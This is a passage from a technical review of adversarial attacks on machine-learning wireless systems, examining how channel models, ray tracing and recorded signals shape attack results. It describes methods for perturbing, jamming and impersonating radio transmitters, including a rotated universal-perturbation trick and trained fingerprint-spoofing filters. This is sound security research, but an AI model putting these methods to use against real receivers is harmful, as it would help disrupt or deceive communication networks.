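To train a surrogate model, a black-box attacker may have to record the victim's transmissions, which reach the attacker and the target receiver over different channels. Earlier work on attack transfer commonly assumed that the surrogate and the target receive inputs from the same distribution, which is hard to guarantee when the two models receive signals through different antennas. *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) examines this problem.

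### One receiver or several

Kim and colleagues also simulated an attacker facing two receivers, each with its own channel and classifier. A perturbation designed for the first receiver had no effect on the second. To fool both receivers with one transmission, they searched for a single perturbation using a weighted sum of the two classifiers' gradients, each corrected for its own channel. This worked better than designing two perturbations separately and adding them. Equal weights worked best when the channels were similar, but when the second receiver's channel was stronger on average, it was best to give the first receiver two thirds of the weight.

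The attack may have failed against the second receiver because of the different channel or the different model, since the two classifiers share an architecture but were trained on different data. The model is probably the smaller factor, because the black-box attack with the same architecture did about as well as its white-box counterpart. Using identical classifiers would have isolated the effect of the channel.

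### A different channel for every sample

The attacker's simulated channel has a separate coefficient for each of the 128 samples. The results show that these coefficients differ. If all 128 were equal, dividing by the coefficient and multiplying by its conjugate would give the same perturbation after scaling, and the three attacks would perform identically. The formula doesn't specify whether neighbouring coefficients are related, but the notation suggests that the researchers drew each one independently.

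This choice has a large effect on an attacker who ignores the channel. As an illustration, take a perturbation with equal energy in all 128 samples and suppose that the channel changes only its phase. If it rotates the whole block by 60 degrees, half of the useful component remains. If each sample instead gets its own random phase, the contributions mostly cancel. The average of 128 random cosines has a typical size of

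1/√(2 × 128) = 1/16,

and it is as likely to help the classifier as to harm it. The received power is the same in both cases, but an attacker facing independent phases would need 256 times as much power to restore a useful component of that size to its full strength.

The chance of success differs even more. A single random phase applied to the whole block falls within 60 degrees of the correct phase a third of the time, which leaves the attacker at least half of the useful component. With 128 independent phases, the attacker practically never keeps that much.

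A single phase usually describes a signal like those in RadioML better than separate coefficients do. A channel changes substantially once the transmitter or receiver has moved about half a wavelength, or 6 cm at 2.4 GHz. For the channel to change that much between samples 5 microseconds apart, the transmitter or receiver would have to move at about 12 km/s, faster than a satellite in orbit. Separate coefficients make more sense for systems such as Wi-Fi and 5G, which divide a wide band into many narrow subcarriers that fade differently, though neighbouring subcarriers tend to fade alike.

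Independent coefficients therefore make the channel-blind attack look weaker than it would be over most real channels. They may also exaggerate how selective a perturbation is, because with one phase per receiver, a perturbation designed for the first receiver would sometimes also reach the second at a harmful angle.

Unrelated channel coefficients also make channel knowledge look more valuable and harder to get. An attacker could not measure 128 of them in time to use them, but an attacker facing a single unknown phase may not need to measure anything. Sending a universal perturbation four times, rotated by 90 degrees each time, would bring one of the four transmissions within 45 degrees of the right phase and preserve at least 71% of the useful component. This works only if the channel and the frequency offset stay steady across the four transmissions.

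### Whether the coefficients carry a phase

The argument about cancelling assumes that the simulated coefficients have random phases, which the paper leaves unclear. Kim and colleagues declare the coefficients complex, use their conjugates, and attribute the channel-blind attack's failure partly to phase changes. But they draw the fading from "Rayleigh(0,1)", and a Rayleigh distribution describes only the magnitude of a complex coefficient, so numbers drawn directly from it are positive and have no phase.

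Some researchers simulate fading as a magnitude without a phase. For example, *ProductAE* (2023), a paper on learned error-correcting codes, generates each fading value as √(u² + v²), where u and v are Gaussian random numbers. This is reasonable for a receiver that has already corrected the phase of the signal it is meant to decode. It would be wrong for an attacker's signal, because the receiver corrects for the victim's channel and not the attacker's.

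The evidence from the results is mixed. If the coefficients had no phase, everything would arrive with the right sign, and a channel-blind attack would lose only about 1 dB against the maximum-received-power attack in the first-order formula. Such a small loss would hardly explain a result close to that of no attack.

The distribution-only attack suggests the opposite. If the phases are uniformly random, the attacker cannot predict them from their distribution and so cannot aim the perturbation. Yet Kim and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations can force misclassification even with this limited information. The perturbations may have worked through power alone, but the researchers describe no control test with noise that would show this. The simulation code would settle the question.

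### Where the power is measured

At the simulation's settings, path loss multiplies each coefficient by 10^(−2.7), or about 0.002. Because the coefficients act on amplitude, the received power is multiplied by the square of this factor, 10^(−5.4), a loss of 54 dB. Engineers normally apply a path-loss exponent to power, which would give a loss of 27 dB here.

Kim and colleagues limit the attacker's transmitted power, but plot their results against the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) without saying where they measure it. If they compared transmitted power with the receiver's noise, a perturbation at a PNR of 0 dB would arrive about 54 dB below the noise and have almost no effect. If they measured both at the receiver, the transmitter would be much stronger than the plots seem to show.

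They probably did not equalise the received power either. Inversion delivers an exact copy of δ⁰, so at equal received power it should have been among the best targeted attacks, but it did poorly. They may have held transmit power fixed but left the average path loss out of the PNR, which would fit both observations.

The noise error in the 2016 dataset adds another uncertainty. If the researchers calculated the noise from the 10 dB label, the true PNRs are 10 dB higher than the plotted ones. The comparison between attacks is still valid despite these problems, because all the attacks face the same limit. But a reader cannot tell from the plots how powerful or close a real attacker would have to be.

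### Attacks on learned transmitters and receivers

Many later simulations test attacks on autoencoder communication systems, in which two neural networks are trained together, one to encode a message as a radio signal and the other to decode it. The usual measure of damage is the block error rate, the share of messages decoded wrongly. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems* (2019), Sadeghi and Larsson tested such an attack with noise as the only channel effect and suggested Rayleigh fading for further study.

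Researchers still often leave out the attacker's channel. *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack on Intelligent End-to-End Autoencoder-based Communication System* (2025) passes the legitimate signal through a channel but adds the perturbation afterwards. In *Intelligent Disruption* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compare 17 earlier studies and report that only four model the attacker's channel.

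Jiang and colleagues model the attack channel. They simulate four attackers, one per receiver, each with 16 antennas, and include path loss and the correlation between an attacker's antennas. A neural network takes the attack channel as an input and generates a perturbation to match it. This method had the highest success rate of the six they compared, and its success rate varied least as the channels changed.

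The attackers in this study are synchronised with the transmitter, and the network receives the attack-channel coefficients for each transmission. These coefficients change independently from one symbol to the next, so the simulated attacker knows the current state of a channel that would be extremely hard to track. The study presents this as a worst-case analysis. Its success rate counts every wrongly decoded message sent within the power limit, including those that fading or noise would have corrupted anyway.

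Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, assume a more limited black-box attacker, which knows the message format and the type of channel but cannot access or query the target networks. The attacker trains its own autoencoders, evolves perturbations that harm several of them at once, and combines these into a single universal perturbation.

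The researchers first tested the attack with noise alone, then added Rayleigh and Rician fading, errors in channel estimates, timing and frequency offsets, and extra path loss. They trained a separate autoencoder for each fading model and subtracted the block errors that occurred without an attack. At a PSR of −6 dB, the perturbation still caused additional errors under all these conditions, but fewer as path loss increased. The researchers describe the fading tests only in words, so it is not entirely clear whether the perturbation had its own fading channel.

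Ho and colleagues also measured how much testing a perturbation on the noise used to design it overstates its success. In a white-box test at a PSR of −6 dB, their search algorithm tried each candidate on one random noise sample per message. The selected perturbations corrupted 68% of messages with that noise but 24% with fresh noise, so reporting the search score would have made the attack look almost three times as effective as it was. Using ten noise samples per message reduced the search score to 39% and left the success rate on fresh noise almost unchanged.

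### When the victim's channel is unknown

An attacker may also need to know the victim's channel, Hₜ, because the best perturbation depends on the signal it has to disturb. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker, 2026) measured how much this knowledge matters for 5G by attacking two neural receivers, Sionna's NeuralReceiver and DeepRx. Each receiver estimates how likely every bit is to be 0 or 1, then passes the estimates to a conventional decoder that corrects errors over ten rounds. The victim's signal went through a standard 3GPP channel model.

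Ordinary gradient attacks did no better than Gaussian noise of the same power. The decoder shrinks the gradient by more than four orders of magnitude over its ten rounds, which leaves the attack algorithm almost no gradient to use and makes the system look more robust than it is. Saini and colleagues tried two attacks designed to avoid this problem. One measures the damage after every round, so that the early rounds still supply a usable gradient. The other targets the bit estimates before they enter the decoder.

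When the attacker knew the exact channel, both new attacks corrupted practically every block at all the PSRs tested. When the same perturbations were applied to channels the attacker had not seen, at a PSR of −12 dB, the attack on the decoder's rounds corrupted about 0.014% of the NeuralReceiver's blocks, while the attack on the bit estimates corrupted 23%. For DeepRx, the figures were about 0.001% and 3%. At −4 dB, each attack corrupted more than half of the blocks on both receivers.

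The second attack probably still works when the channel changes because it concentrates on the pilot symbols, whose positions don't depend on the channel. Two attacks that look equally damaging with full channel knowledge can therefore differ by a factor of more than a thousand without it.

Even without knowing the victim's channel, this simulated attacker has an advantage over a real one. Saini and colleagues add the perturbation directly at the receiver's antennas with perfect synchronisation, and they state that their results establish a weakness in the receiver model, not an attack that someone could carry out by radio. The simulated attacker chooses all 3,584 perturbation values, 1,792 for each of the receiver's two antennas. An attacker with one transmitting antenna could choose only 1,792, and the channel would determine how they reached both receiving antennas.

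## What ray tracing and digital twins add

Rayleigh fading models reflections as random and doesn't represent any particular place. More detailed models reproduce the reflections typical of a kind of place, such as a city centre, and ray tracing computes the reflections in one actual place from a 3D map. Ray tracing could help show whether an attacker on a given street corner would succeed, but only if the computed channels resemble the real ones.

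### Standard statistical models

3GPP, the organisation that standardises mobile networks, sets out its channel models in its report TR 38.901. Morais, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) compare three of these models with ray tracing in *Comparing Stochastic and Ray-tracing Datasets in Machine Learning for Wireless Applications*. The simplest, TDL (tapped delay line), is a table of each echo's delay and average power. A simulator scales the delays to suit the chosen environment and draws a random strength and phase for every echo. CDL (clustered delay line) groups the echoes into clusters with fixed directions, so it can represent antenna arrays. UMa (urban macrocell) draws new clusters at random for each link, using statistics for city base stations.

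None of these models describes a particular street. When a user moves, the simulator keeps the delay and angle of each cluster of echoes constant and rotates its phase at a steady rate, whereas real echoes appear and vanish as the user turns a corner. TR 38.901's optional spatial consistency feature gives nearby positions similar clusters. Without it, two phones a metre apart can get unrelated echoes.

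The attacker's and victim's channels can be unrelated in the same way. *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates the attacker's channel separately, from a statistical model. The victim is a phone that estimates its channel from the base station's pilots, compresses the estimate with a neural network and reports it back. The attacker transmits during the pilots, so the estimate is already corrupted when the phone compresses and reports it.

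The measure of damage is the normalised mean squared error (NMSE), the power of the error divided by the power of the true channel. When the attacker transmitted 4 dB less power than the base station, the NMSE reached 0.84 dB, so the error had more power than the true channel. Gaussian noise of the same transmitted power gave an NMSE of −10.31 dB, or about 9% of the true channel's power.

The attacker in this test never observes the current channels but knows their statistics, including the direction and phase of the direct path from attacker to phone. In the main result, the direct path carries ten times as much power as all the scattered paths combined, so the attacker in effect knows most of its channel to the phone.

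A statistical model also limits how much "unseen" channels can differ from those used to design an attack. Saini and colleagues tested their perturbations against 5G receivers on new channels drawn from the same profile they had used for the design, CDL-C with a delay spread of 100 nanoseconds. The perturbations still worked, but this is an easier test than moving to another street.

### Computing a channel from a map

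A ray tracer starts from a 3D model of a place, with a material assigned to each surface, and the positions of two antennas. It searches for the routes by which radio waves can travel between them, such as directly, by reflection or around the edge of a building. Modesto, Mozart and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Ray Tracing-Based Wireless Channels Generation for Real-Time Network Digital Twins*, list what it computes for each path: a gain a, a phase φ, a delay τ, and the angles at which the path leaves and arrives. Adding up the paths gives the channel at frequency f:

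h(f) = Σₖ aₖ exp[i(φₖ − 2πfτₖ)].

Ray tracing takes longer as the scene becomes more detailed, so researchers often simplify the scene. Modesto and colleagues also warn that different ray tracers can produce very different results.

Two tools have made ray tracing easy to use. NVIDIA's Sionna RT is a ray tracer that can also compute how the channel would change if, for example, a wall conducted electricity better, so researchers can fit a scene to measurements. *DeepMIMO* (2019) offers channels precomputed with Wireless InSite, a commercial ray tracer. Its example scene has 18 base stations and more than a million user positions. Researchers choose the scene, antennas and bandwidth, and anyone who makes the same choices gets the same dataset.

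Because all the channels come from one scene, they are related as real channels are. Two users a metre apart are near the same buildings, so their paths differ only slightly. An attacker and a victim on the same street may both reach the base station through the same gap between buildings, which would make them hard to separate by direction even with many antennas. If the attacker is around the corner, a building may block the attacker's signal but not the victim's. A statistical model can make the average amount of blocking realistic, but it cannot show which locations an attack would work from.

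### Statistical and ray-traced data compared

Morais and colleagues tested whether the choice of channel data matters for two learned models, one that compresses a channel estimate into 32 numbers and reconstructs it, and one that predicts the channel a few milliseconds ahead from its recent past. They trained each model on one kind of data and tested it on others, using DeepMIMO scenes of New York, Los Angeles and the campus of Arizona State University. The table gives some of the NMSEs, where lower is better and 0 dB is the score for always guessing zero.

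| Task | Training data | Error on the same kind of data | Error on a ray-traced scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | CDL-C | −27.3 dB | −4.5 dB (New York) |
| Compression | UMa | −6.2 dB | −13.1 dB (New York) |
| Compression | New York, ray-traced | −22.7 dB | −21.4 dB (Los Angeles) |
| Prediction, 5 ms ahead | TDL-A | −15.8 dB | +11.0 dB (campus) |
| Prediction, 5 ms ahead | CDL-C | −17.2 dB | +12.2 dB (campus) |
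| Prediction, 5 ms ahead | UMa | −12.2 dB | +7.8 dB (campus) |

The compression results show that testing on statistical data can make the error look too low or too high. A model trained on CDL-C had an error of 0.2% of the channel's power when tested on CDL-C, but 35% in the simulated New York. For a model trained on UMa, the error fell from 24% on UMa to 5% in New York, probably because UMa's varied clusters are harder to compress than the channels of a real city layout. Retraining on 1% of the target data improved the models by 5.6 dB on average.

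Prediction failed completely when the researchers trained a model on statistical channels and tested it on ray-traced ones, and it also failed in the opposite direction. They attribute this to differences in how the channels change over time. In the statistical data, a predictor only has to learn how phases rotate, while in the ray-traced campus data the delays and angles change as well. A model trained and tested on the campus data reached only −8.6 dB.

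Some of the failure may come from scaling instead. The researchers divided each prediction dataset by its largest value. If the campus data include signal loss over distance, this would make most of their values far smaller than those the model was trained on.

Attackers who measure their channel also have to predict it, because the measurement is already old when they transmit. These results suggest that such an attacker would find this easier in a statistical simulation than on the ray-traced campus. However, Morais and colleagues used ray tracing as a stand-in for reality and made no measurements, so their prediction errors show how much the two kinds of simulation differ, but not which one is closer to a real street.

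### Ray tracing against measurements

Manukyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitations of Ray-Tracing for Learning-Based RF Tasks in Urban Environments*, compared signal strengths simulated in Sionna RT with those measured at 1,664 positions in central Rome. They built the scene from a public map by raising most building outlines to 10 metres and treating every surface as concrete. For each of six base stations, they computed the rank correlation between simulated and measured strengths, which is 1 if both put the positions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

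The correlations initially ranged from 0.11 to 0.54. Adjusting the height and direction of the base-station antennas raised them to between 0.26 and 0.74, but five of the six were still 0.35 or lower. The best height for most antennas was 40 metres, far above the simulated roofs, so the adjustment may partly compensate for other errors in the scene. The researchers chose these settings by how well the simulation then matched the measurements, which may make it look better than it would in a new district.

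Most of the ray tracer's settings had almost no effect on the results. Switching reflections on or off changed nothing, which is odd because reflections should matter for any user without a direct path to the base station.

They then used the signal strengths to locate phones by comparing each phone's readings with those at known positions.

| Reference positions | Phone to be located | Average error after adjustment |
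|---|---|---|
| Measured | Measured | 118 m |
| Simulated | Simulated | 86 m |
| Simulated | Measured | 227 m |

An attack study run entirely in the simulator would start from the 86-metre error, so its target would appear to be a fairly good locator. If an operator used the same simulated data to locate real phones, the error would be 227 metres before any attack. A success criterion such as "wrong by more than 200 metres" would therefore mean something different in each setting.

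Rauf, Sanyal and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying System Level KPI Deviations of Sionna RT*, examined how ray-tracing errors affect a working 5G link. They measured the channel between two antennas at 20 positions in a small laboratory and simulated the same channels in the ray tracer Sionna RT. They played both sets through a channel emulator between a 5G base station and a modem, and recorded the signal's strength and quality. Since the equipment stayed the same, differences between the two sets of results came mainly from the ray tracing.

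The errors were largest around the furniture. The simulated scene treated thin plywood cupboards as ordinary wood and did not represent a table's metal legs properly. Another large error occurred 35 cm in front of the transmitting antenna, where the ray tracer's antenna model becomes less accurate because it assumes a distant receiver. The simulation also used a standard 3GPP antenna pattern rather than the actual horn antennas' pattern, which could have added to the errors.

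Rauf and colleagues map the errors across the room instead of giving an overall average. For attacks, received signal strength matters most directly. If a ray tracer overestimates the attacker's signal by 6 dB, the PSR at the receiver is also 6 dB too high, and a real attacker would need four times the power to reach the simulated PSR.

### Simulated cities and a real street

Patel (2026), in *Do Ray-Traced Cities Make a Better Channel Prior for an Unseen Site?*, tested ray-traced channels against 3GPP's CDL model on measured data. A base station estimates each user's channel from a few noisy pilots. Its estimates are better if it knows the channel's covariance, which describes how the values at different antennas and frequencies tend to vary together. A new base station has no measurements from which to compute the covariance, so it starts with a general assumption about it, called a prior.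 Patel compared a prior computed from CDL channels with one pooled from ray-traced cities.

Patel pre-registered the study, writing down the expected outcome and the pass mark before running each main experiment. The simulation used 14 scenes in Sionna RT. Four were cities supplied with the software, and the other ten were areas of New York State built from public maps. Each scene in turn served as the unseen site, with the prior pooled from the other 13.

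In simulation, the ray-traced prior outperformed CDL at 11 of the 14 sites, and its average advantage across all 14 was 0.29 dB. It came within about 0.6 dB of an estimator trained on the site, and CDL needed 50 measurements from the site to match it. Pooling source cities reduced the loss from a badly matched city. With a single source city, the worst draw was on average 3.99 dB behind the site-trained estimator, compared with 0.82 dB for a pool of eight.

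Patel then used channels measured on a street, with a transmitter pulled along by hand and three antenna arrays on the front of a building. Patel simulated all 14 scenes again to match the measurement's frequency and antennas. This time the ray-traced prior was 3.2 to 4.1 dB worse than CDL, so its error power was about 2 to 2.5 times as high. The table gives the NMSE for each array.

| Source of the prior | Array A | Array B | Array C |
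|---|---|---|---|
| Ray-traced, 14 scenes, mirror-like reflections | −14.7 dB | −13.4 dB | −14.4 dB |
| Ray-traced, 7 scenes, with scattering, users too far away | −17.6 dB | −17.0 dB | −17.5 dB |
| Ray-traced, 7 scenes, tuned scattering, users at real distances | −16.0 dB | −15.5 dB | −16.0 dB |
| CDL | −17.9 dB | −17.5 dB | −17.9 dB |
| Measurements from the street itself | −20.5 dB | −20.2 dB | −20.4 dB |

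The simulated channels had too few echoes. In them, 89% to 100% of the energy arrived in the first 160 nanoseconds, compared with 79% to 84% on the real street and 78% in CDL. The ray tracer had modelled only mirror-like reflections and waves passing through materials. Real walls also scatter waves in many directions, so Patel added scattering and diffraction around edges for seven of the scenes. This narrowed the gap with CDL to 0.3 to 0.5 dB.

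The improvement depended partly on another error. Half of the simulated users stood more than 46 metres from the antennas, while the typical distance on the real street was 18 to 20 metres. When Patel moved the simulated users to within 12 to 30 metres, the direct path became more dominant and the ray-traced prior fell 2.9 dB behind CDL on array A. It was still about 2 dB behind on every array when Patel used 50 street measurements to choose the amount of scattering. The remaining echoes may come from things the maps leave out, such as vehicles, trees and street furniture. The scattering and distance checks were exploratory because Patel designed them after seeing the main result.

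Testing on the same simulator that supplied the prior made ray tracing look better than it was. Channel prediction in the simulated cities had a similar problem. A simple method beat neural networks by 1.8 to 12 dB when predicting 2 milliseconds or more ahead, but it assumes that a moving user's signal paths stay the same while the phase of each path rotates steadily, which is also how Sionna RT simulates short movements. An attacker who predicted their channel this way would get the same undeserved advantage.

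Errors in measured data can also distort results. In a follow-up, Patel examined how far CDL falls short of a site-trained estimator and initially found a gap of 10 to 12 dB in a factory hall. However, the recordings' timing had drifted so far that the software was mostly analysing noise. After correction, the gap was 2.1 to 2.8 dB, about the same as on the street. The largest gap, 4.7 dB, was in a small laboratory room.

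Patel's paper is a single-author preprint, and all its measured channels come from one channel sounder, the equipment that records them. The test of the city scenes used one street, where most positions had a direct path to the antennas. Patel had already scored CDL on the test data in a pilot, so the test was not blind. The large reversal is good evidence that success in simulated cities does not guarantee success on a real street, but weaker evidence that CDL is generally better.

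Patel tested channel estimation, not attacks, so the effect of the missing echoes on an attack is uncertain. With fewer delayed copies, a perturbation arrives less distorted and a single phase correction compensates for more of the channel's effect, which would make the attack look stronger than it is. But a cleaner channel also makes the signal easier for the victim's receiver to process, so the receiver may withstand a perturbation that would defeat it on the real street.

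### Fitting a digital twin to its site

A digital twin goes further than a map-based simulation because its operators keep it up to date. *Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* (Liu, Garcia Sanchez et al., 2026) describes a repeating cycle of measuring the network, updating the model, predicting the effect of possible changes and applying the best one. By this definition, a scene built from a map and never checked is not yet a digital twin.

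*Calibrating the Digital Twin Channel* (Tarafder, Oyekola and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to fit a simulated channel to measurements. Engineers can adjust the materials in the scene, correct the positions of the antennas, or leave the scene unchanged and train a model to correct the ray tracer's output. *Ray-Traced Augmentation for Signal Strength Based Localization* (2026) notes that even a locator based only on signal strength needs such a correction, because the scene and the radios' properties are never described perfectly.

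Tarafder and colleagues correct ray-tracing output for a fixed 95 GHz link in a laboratory. Their ray tracer put too little energy into the earliest part of the channel and gave almost the same delay spread every time. The delay spread in real recordings varied much more because of unstable oscillators and other hardware effects. The correction reduced the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic between the simulated and measured delay spreads from 0.86 to 0.05, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they are completely separate.

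This kind of correction matches the statistics of a set of channels, not each individual channel. That may be enough to test an attack designed to work on average, such as a universal perturbation, but it does not help an attacker trying to compute the exact channel to the target from the twin. At 3.5 GHz, a wall that is 7 mm out of place in the model can make a reflected path 1.4 cm too long, enough to halve the perturbation's useful component. A test that gives the attacker the exact ray-traced channel therefore assumes more accurate knowledge than a map could provide.

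Calibration also may not carry over from one part of a site to another. Patel fitted the materials of a simulated hallway to measurements from one end, then used the model as a prior at the other end. When the estimator treated each antenna separately, the calibrated model was slightly better than CDL. Across the whole array it was 4.5 dB worse, because it did not reproduce how the signal differed between antennas. The hallway model had only three surfaces, so a more detailed one might do better.

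An attack on a receiver with several antennas depends on these differences because they determine how the attacker's signal combines with the victim's. Fifty measurements from the far end brought CDL within 2.4 dB of a site-trained estimator, while the calibrated model without them was 11.6 dB away.

### Receivers trained in simulation

The victim's model may also have been trained on simulated channels, and it can then perform badly on real radio signals even without an attack. Developers often retrain such models on recorded signals. For example, Baytekin and colleagues, cited by Tarafder and colleagues, trained a neural receiver on a varied version of a 3GPP city model and then adjusted it using real 5G uplink signals.

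The receiver's own errors affect how damaging an attack appears. Patel's estimator for array A with the ray-traced prior has an error of 3.4% of the channel's power, and the one trained on the street has an error of 0.9%. If an attack added the same independent error to both, equal to 3% of the channel's power, the first estimator's error would increase by 2.8 dB and the second's by 6.4 dB. An evaluator who compared only these increases would wrongly conclude that the street-trained estimator was easier to attack.

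The reverse can happen when an attack counts as successful only if the error passes a threshold. If the receiver fails above 5% error, the attack defeats only the estimator with the ray-traced prior, which was already close to that threshold. An evaluator therefore needs the receiver's results without an attack in each setting.

### Attacks tested on ray-traced channels

Several attack studies use ray-traced data, particularly for beam prediction. At millimetre-wave frequencies, above about 30 GHz, a base station has to focus its signal into a narrow beam, and trying every beam takes time. A learned model can instead predict the best beam from a few measurements.

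In *Adversarial Machine Learning Security Problems for 6G*, Catak, Catak and Moldsvor (2021) attacked a model in a DeepMIMO scene of two crossing streets. The model predicts the data rate available on each beam from the pilots that base stations receive from a user. With full access to the model, they used the fast gradient sign method to change each input by up to 0.1. This raised the mean squared error of the model's predictions about 40-fold, from 0.00021 to 0.00843.

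This study uses ray tracing to make the victim's data more realistic, but not to simulate how the attack reaches the victim. The perturbation is added directly to the model's input, so the attacker has no position, no channel and no limit on transmitted power. The study also reports no control experiment with noise. The root mean squared error increased from about 0.014 to 0.09. This would harm a user only if it changed which beam ranked first, and the study does not report the chosen beams or the resulting data rates.

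Later work used more scenes. *The Adversarial Security Mitigations of mmWave Beamforming Prediction Models using Defensive Distillation* (2022) uses three from DeepMIMO, two indoors and one outdoors, and describes the link between channels at different positions as a main feature of ray-traced data. A survey, *Navigating the Dual-Use Nature and Security Implications of Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces* (2025), describes white-box attacks on a DeepMIMO system that uses panels of adjustable reflectors to steer radio waves. The effects of three of the four gradient attacks changed little with attack power, but the fourth did more damage as its power increased.

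A researcher could also use the same DeepMIMO data to map where an attack on the base station's receiver works. The dataset contains channels between the base station and many other positions on the street. Since the paths work the same way in both directions, any of these positions could serve as the attacker's, with its stored channel as Hₐ. The researcher would then repeat the attack from each position.

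*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based mmWave Beam Prediction* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) tests an attack without ray tracing. It simulates a square 50 metres wide in which every user has a direct path to the base station. The model uses signal strengths measured on 12 beams to predict the best of 24. Unlike Catak and colleagues, Kim and colleagues compared the designed perturbation with two controls, random noise and equal interference on every beam. At PSRs from −40 to −20 dB, the designed perturbation reduced accuracy much more than either control. At higher PSRs, all three reduced accuracy by similar amounts, so an attacker with enough power would gain little from a careful design.

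This simulation probably makes both the beam choice and the attack too easy. With a clear direct path, the best beam depends mostly on the user's direction, but on a street with blocked paths it may point at a reflecting wall. The attack follows the gradient to change the measured signal strengths directly, which can mean lowering some of them. A jammer can easily raise a measured strength by adding power, but to lower one it would have to cancel part of the base station's signal, which requires knowing that signal's phase at the receiver.

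A search found no study that applies the same attack to statistical, ray-traced and measured channels. The closest is *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024), which attacks receivers that keep retraining as they operate. The attacker corrupts the signals used for retraining, so the receiver learns the wrong behaviour. The attack was effective in four kinds of channel, including COST 2100, a statistical model with some simple geometry. In the COST 2100 test, the attacker's surrogate model had been trained on a simpler channel model, so the attack worked despite some mismatch between the two channel models.

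All four of these channels are simulated. Rauf and colleagues' laboratory method could supply the missing comparison with measured channels for a single room, since it already plays both ray-traced and measured channels through the same 5G equipment. The test would also need an attacker's signal, with its own measured and simulated channels, and a receiver that uses a learned model.

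## Attacks tested on recorded signals and hardware channel emulators

Recorded signals give researchers real data for the victim's side of the link, so they do not have to ask whether a simulation of that side is realistic. The recordings do not include the attacker's side, so researchers either calculate it, as Liu and colleagues did in a trace-driven attack on localisation, or send the attacker's signal through a channel emulator.

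### What a recording preserves

A recording keeps the hardware flaws that fingerprinting models learn, along with echoes, interference from other devices and the receiver's distortions. But it captures them at only one place and time, so if a lorry was parked outside during the recording, its echoes may be in every example.

A recording also cannot include the receiver's reaction to an attack. A receiver adjusts its amplification to the total power at its antenna, so the signal fills the converter's range without clipping. If an attacker's signal were as strong as the victim's, the total power would double and the receiver would reduce its amplification by about 3 dB. In the recording, the amplification is set for the victim's signal alone. A perturbation 30 dB below the signal raises the total power by only 0.1%, so this omission matters mostly in tests of strong attacks.

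The rest of the network does not react either. A Wi-Fi device that gets no acknowledgement for a packet sends it again, possibly with a more robust modulation, but its recorded transmissions stay the same.

### A thousand recorded transmitters

Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, attacked fingerprinting models trained on recordings of 500 Wi-Fi devices and of the ADS-B beacons that 500 aircraft use to broadcast their positions. They also attacked a classifier for the 24 modulations in RadioML 2018.01A. Their contract does not allow them to release the fingerprinting recordings, so other researchers cannot repeat that part of the work.

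In their white-box jamming attack, a second transmitter repeats a short waveform over the victim's signal. They computed this waveform, a universal perturbation, on one set of signals and tested it on another. They simulated the attacker's channel with either no fading or Rayleigh fading. The "high SNR" version of the fading channel had a path loss of 0 dB, so the attacker's signal was on average as strong on arrival as when it was sent.

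| Target | Attacker's channel | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 modulations | No fading | 60% | About 20% |
| 24 modulations | Fading, no path loss | 60% | About 30% |
| Ten best-recognised Wi-Fi devices | Fading, no path loss | 70% | 20% in some cases |

Restuccia and colleagues' main claim, that their attacks reduce accuracy by "up to 3x", comes from the first row, so it applies to the modulation data and an attacker whose signal does not fade. The apparently larger drop on the Wi-Fi data was measured only on the ten devices that the classifier identified most accurately before the attack. Across all 500 devices, the classifier was right 40% of the time before the attack.

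It is hard to tell how much power these attacks need. The researchers limit the attacker's peak transmitted amplitude, but they do not convert this limit to a PSR or compare the attack with random noise. In a test with 20 dB of path loss, the limit goes up to 30, so amplitudes of up to 3 reach the receiver. This is ordinary jamming if the victim's signal has an amplitude near 1.

The attack is also supposed to keep the victim's bit error rate below a limit. In the earlier workshop version, which has the same title, Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020) explain that they could not report bit error rates because their datasets were static. The 2022 version adds a check of a different attack on the aircraft signals, which found no extra bit errors.

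In that second attack, a device disguises itself as another by passing its signal through a short digital filter. The researchers simulated this by filtering recordings of one device to make the classifier take them for another. For three of the ten best-recognised Wi-Fi devices, the imitation worked 28%, 35% and 62% of the time. A real attacker would have to filter the signal before transmitting it, whereas the recordings were filtered afterwards. The order doesn't matter if the channel only weakens, delays and adds up copies of the signal, but it does matter if an amplifier distorts the signal.

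An experiment with five radios of the same model indicates how much a recording loses when an attacker transmits it. An eavesdropping radio recorded the five radios' signals, and five other radios replayed the recordings. The classifier recognised the genuine radios 59% of the time but took the replays for the intended radio only 30% of the time. When the attackers sent their own unmodified signals, the figure was 20%, the same as guessing among five radios.

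After the replay failed, Restuccia and colleagues trained a filter over the air, using the classifier's output probabilities as feedback, and fooled the classifier up to 97% of the time. At that rate, the classifier accepted the imitations more reliably than the real radios. This suggests that the filter exploited whatever the classifier responds to and did not need to copy the hardware flaws faithfully.

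### A physical limit on Wi-Fi perturbations

Another problem with recorded CSI is that an attack algorithm can change it in ways that no radio channel would. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, measured how much attacks depend on such changes. They used four datasets, two for recognising activities such as walking and two for identifying people. For each task, one dataset came from NTU-Fi, recorded in a laboratory, and the other from CSI-Bench, recorded with commercial devices in ordinary buildings. They trained five models on each dataset, ranging from a simple network to a transformer.

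The researchers ran each attack with and without a limit based on the physics of Wi-Fi channels. The limit makes the perturbation change gradually across neighbouring subcarriers, as it would if echoes had caused it. It also smooths the perturbation over time, because people and objects move at limited speeds. It makes the perturbation vary across antennas in the same pattern as the clean recording, then scales the result to the permitted power.

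The table gives average success rates. The white-box and transferred attacks used PSRs from −40 to −5 dB, while the universal attack used only −10 dB.

| Attack | Task | Recordings | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Activity | NTU-Fi | 53.5% | 27.1% |
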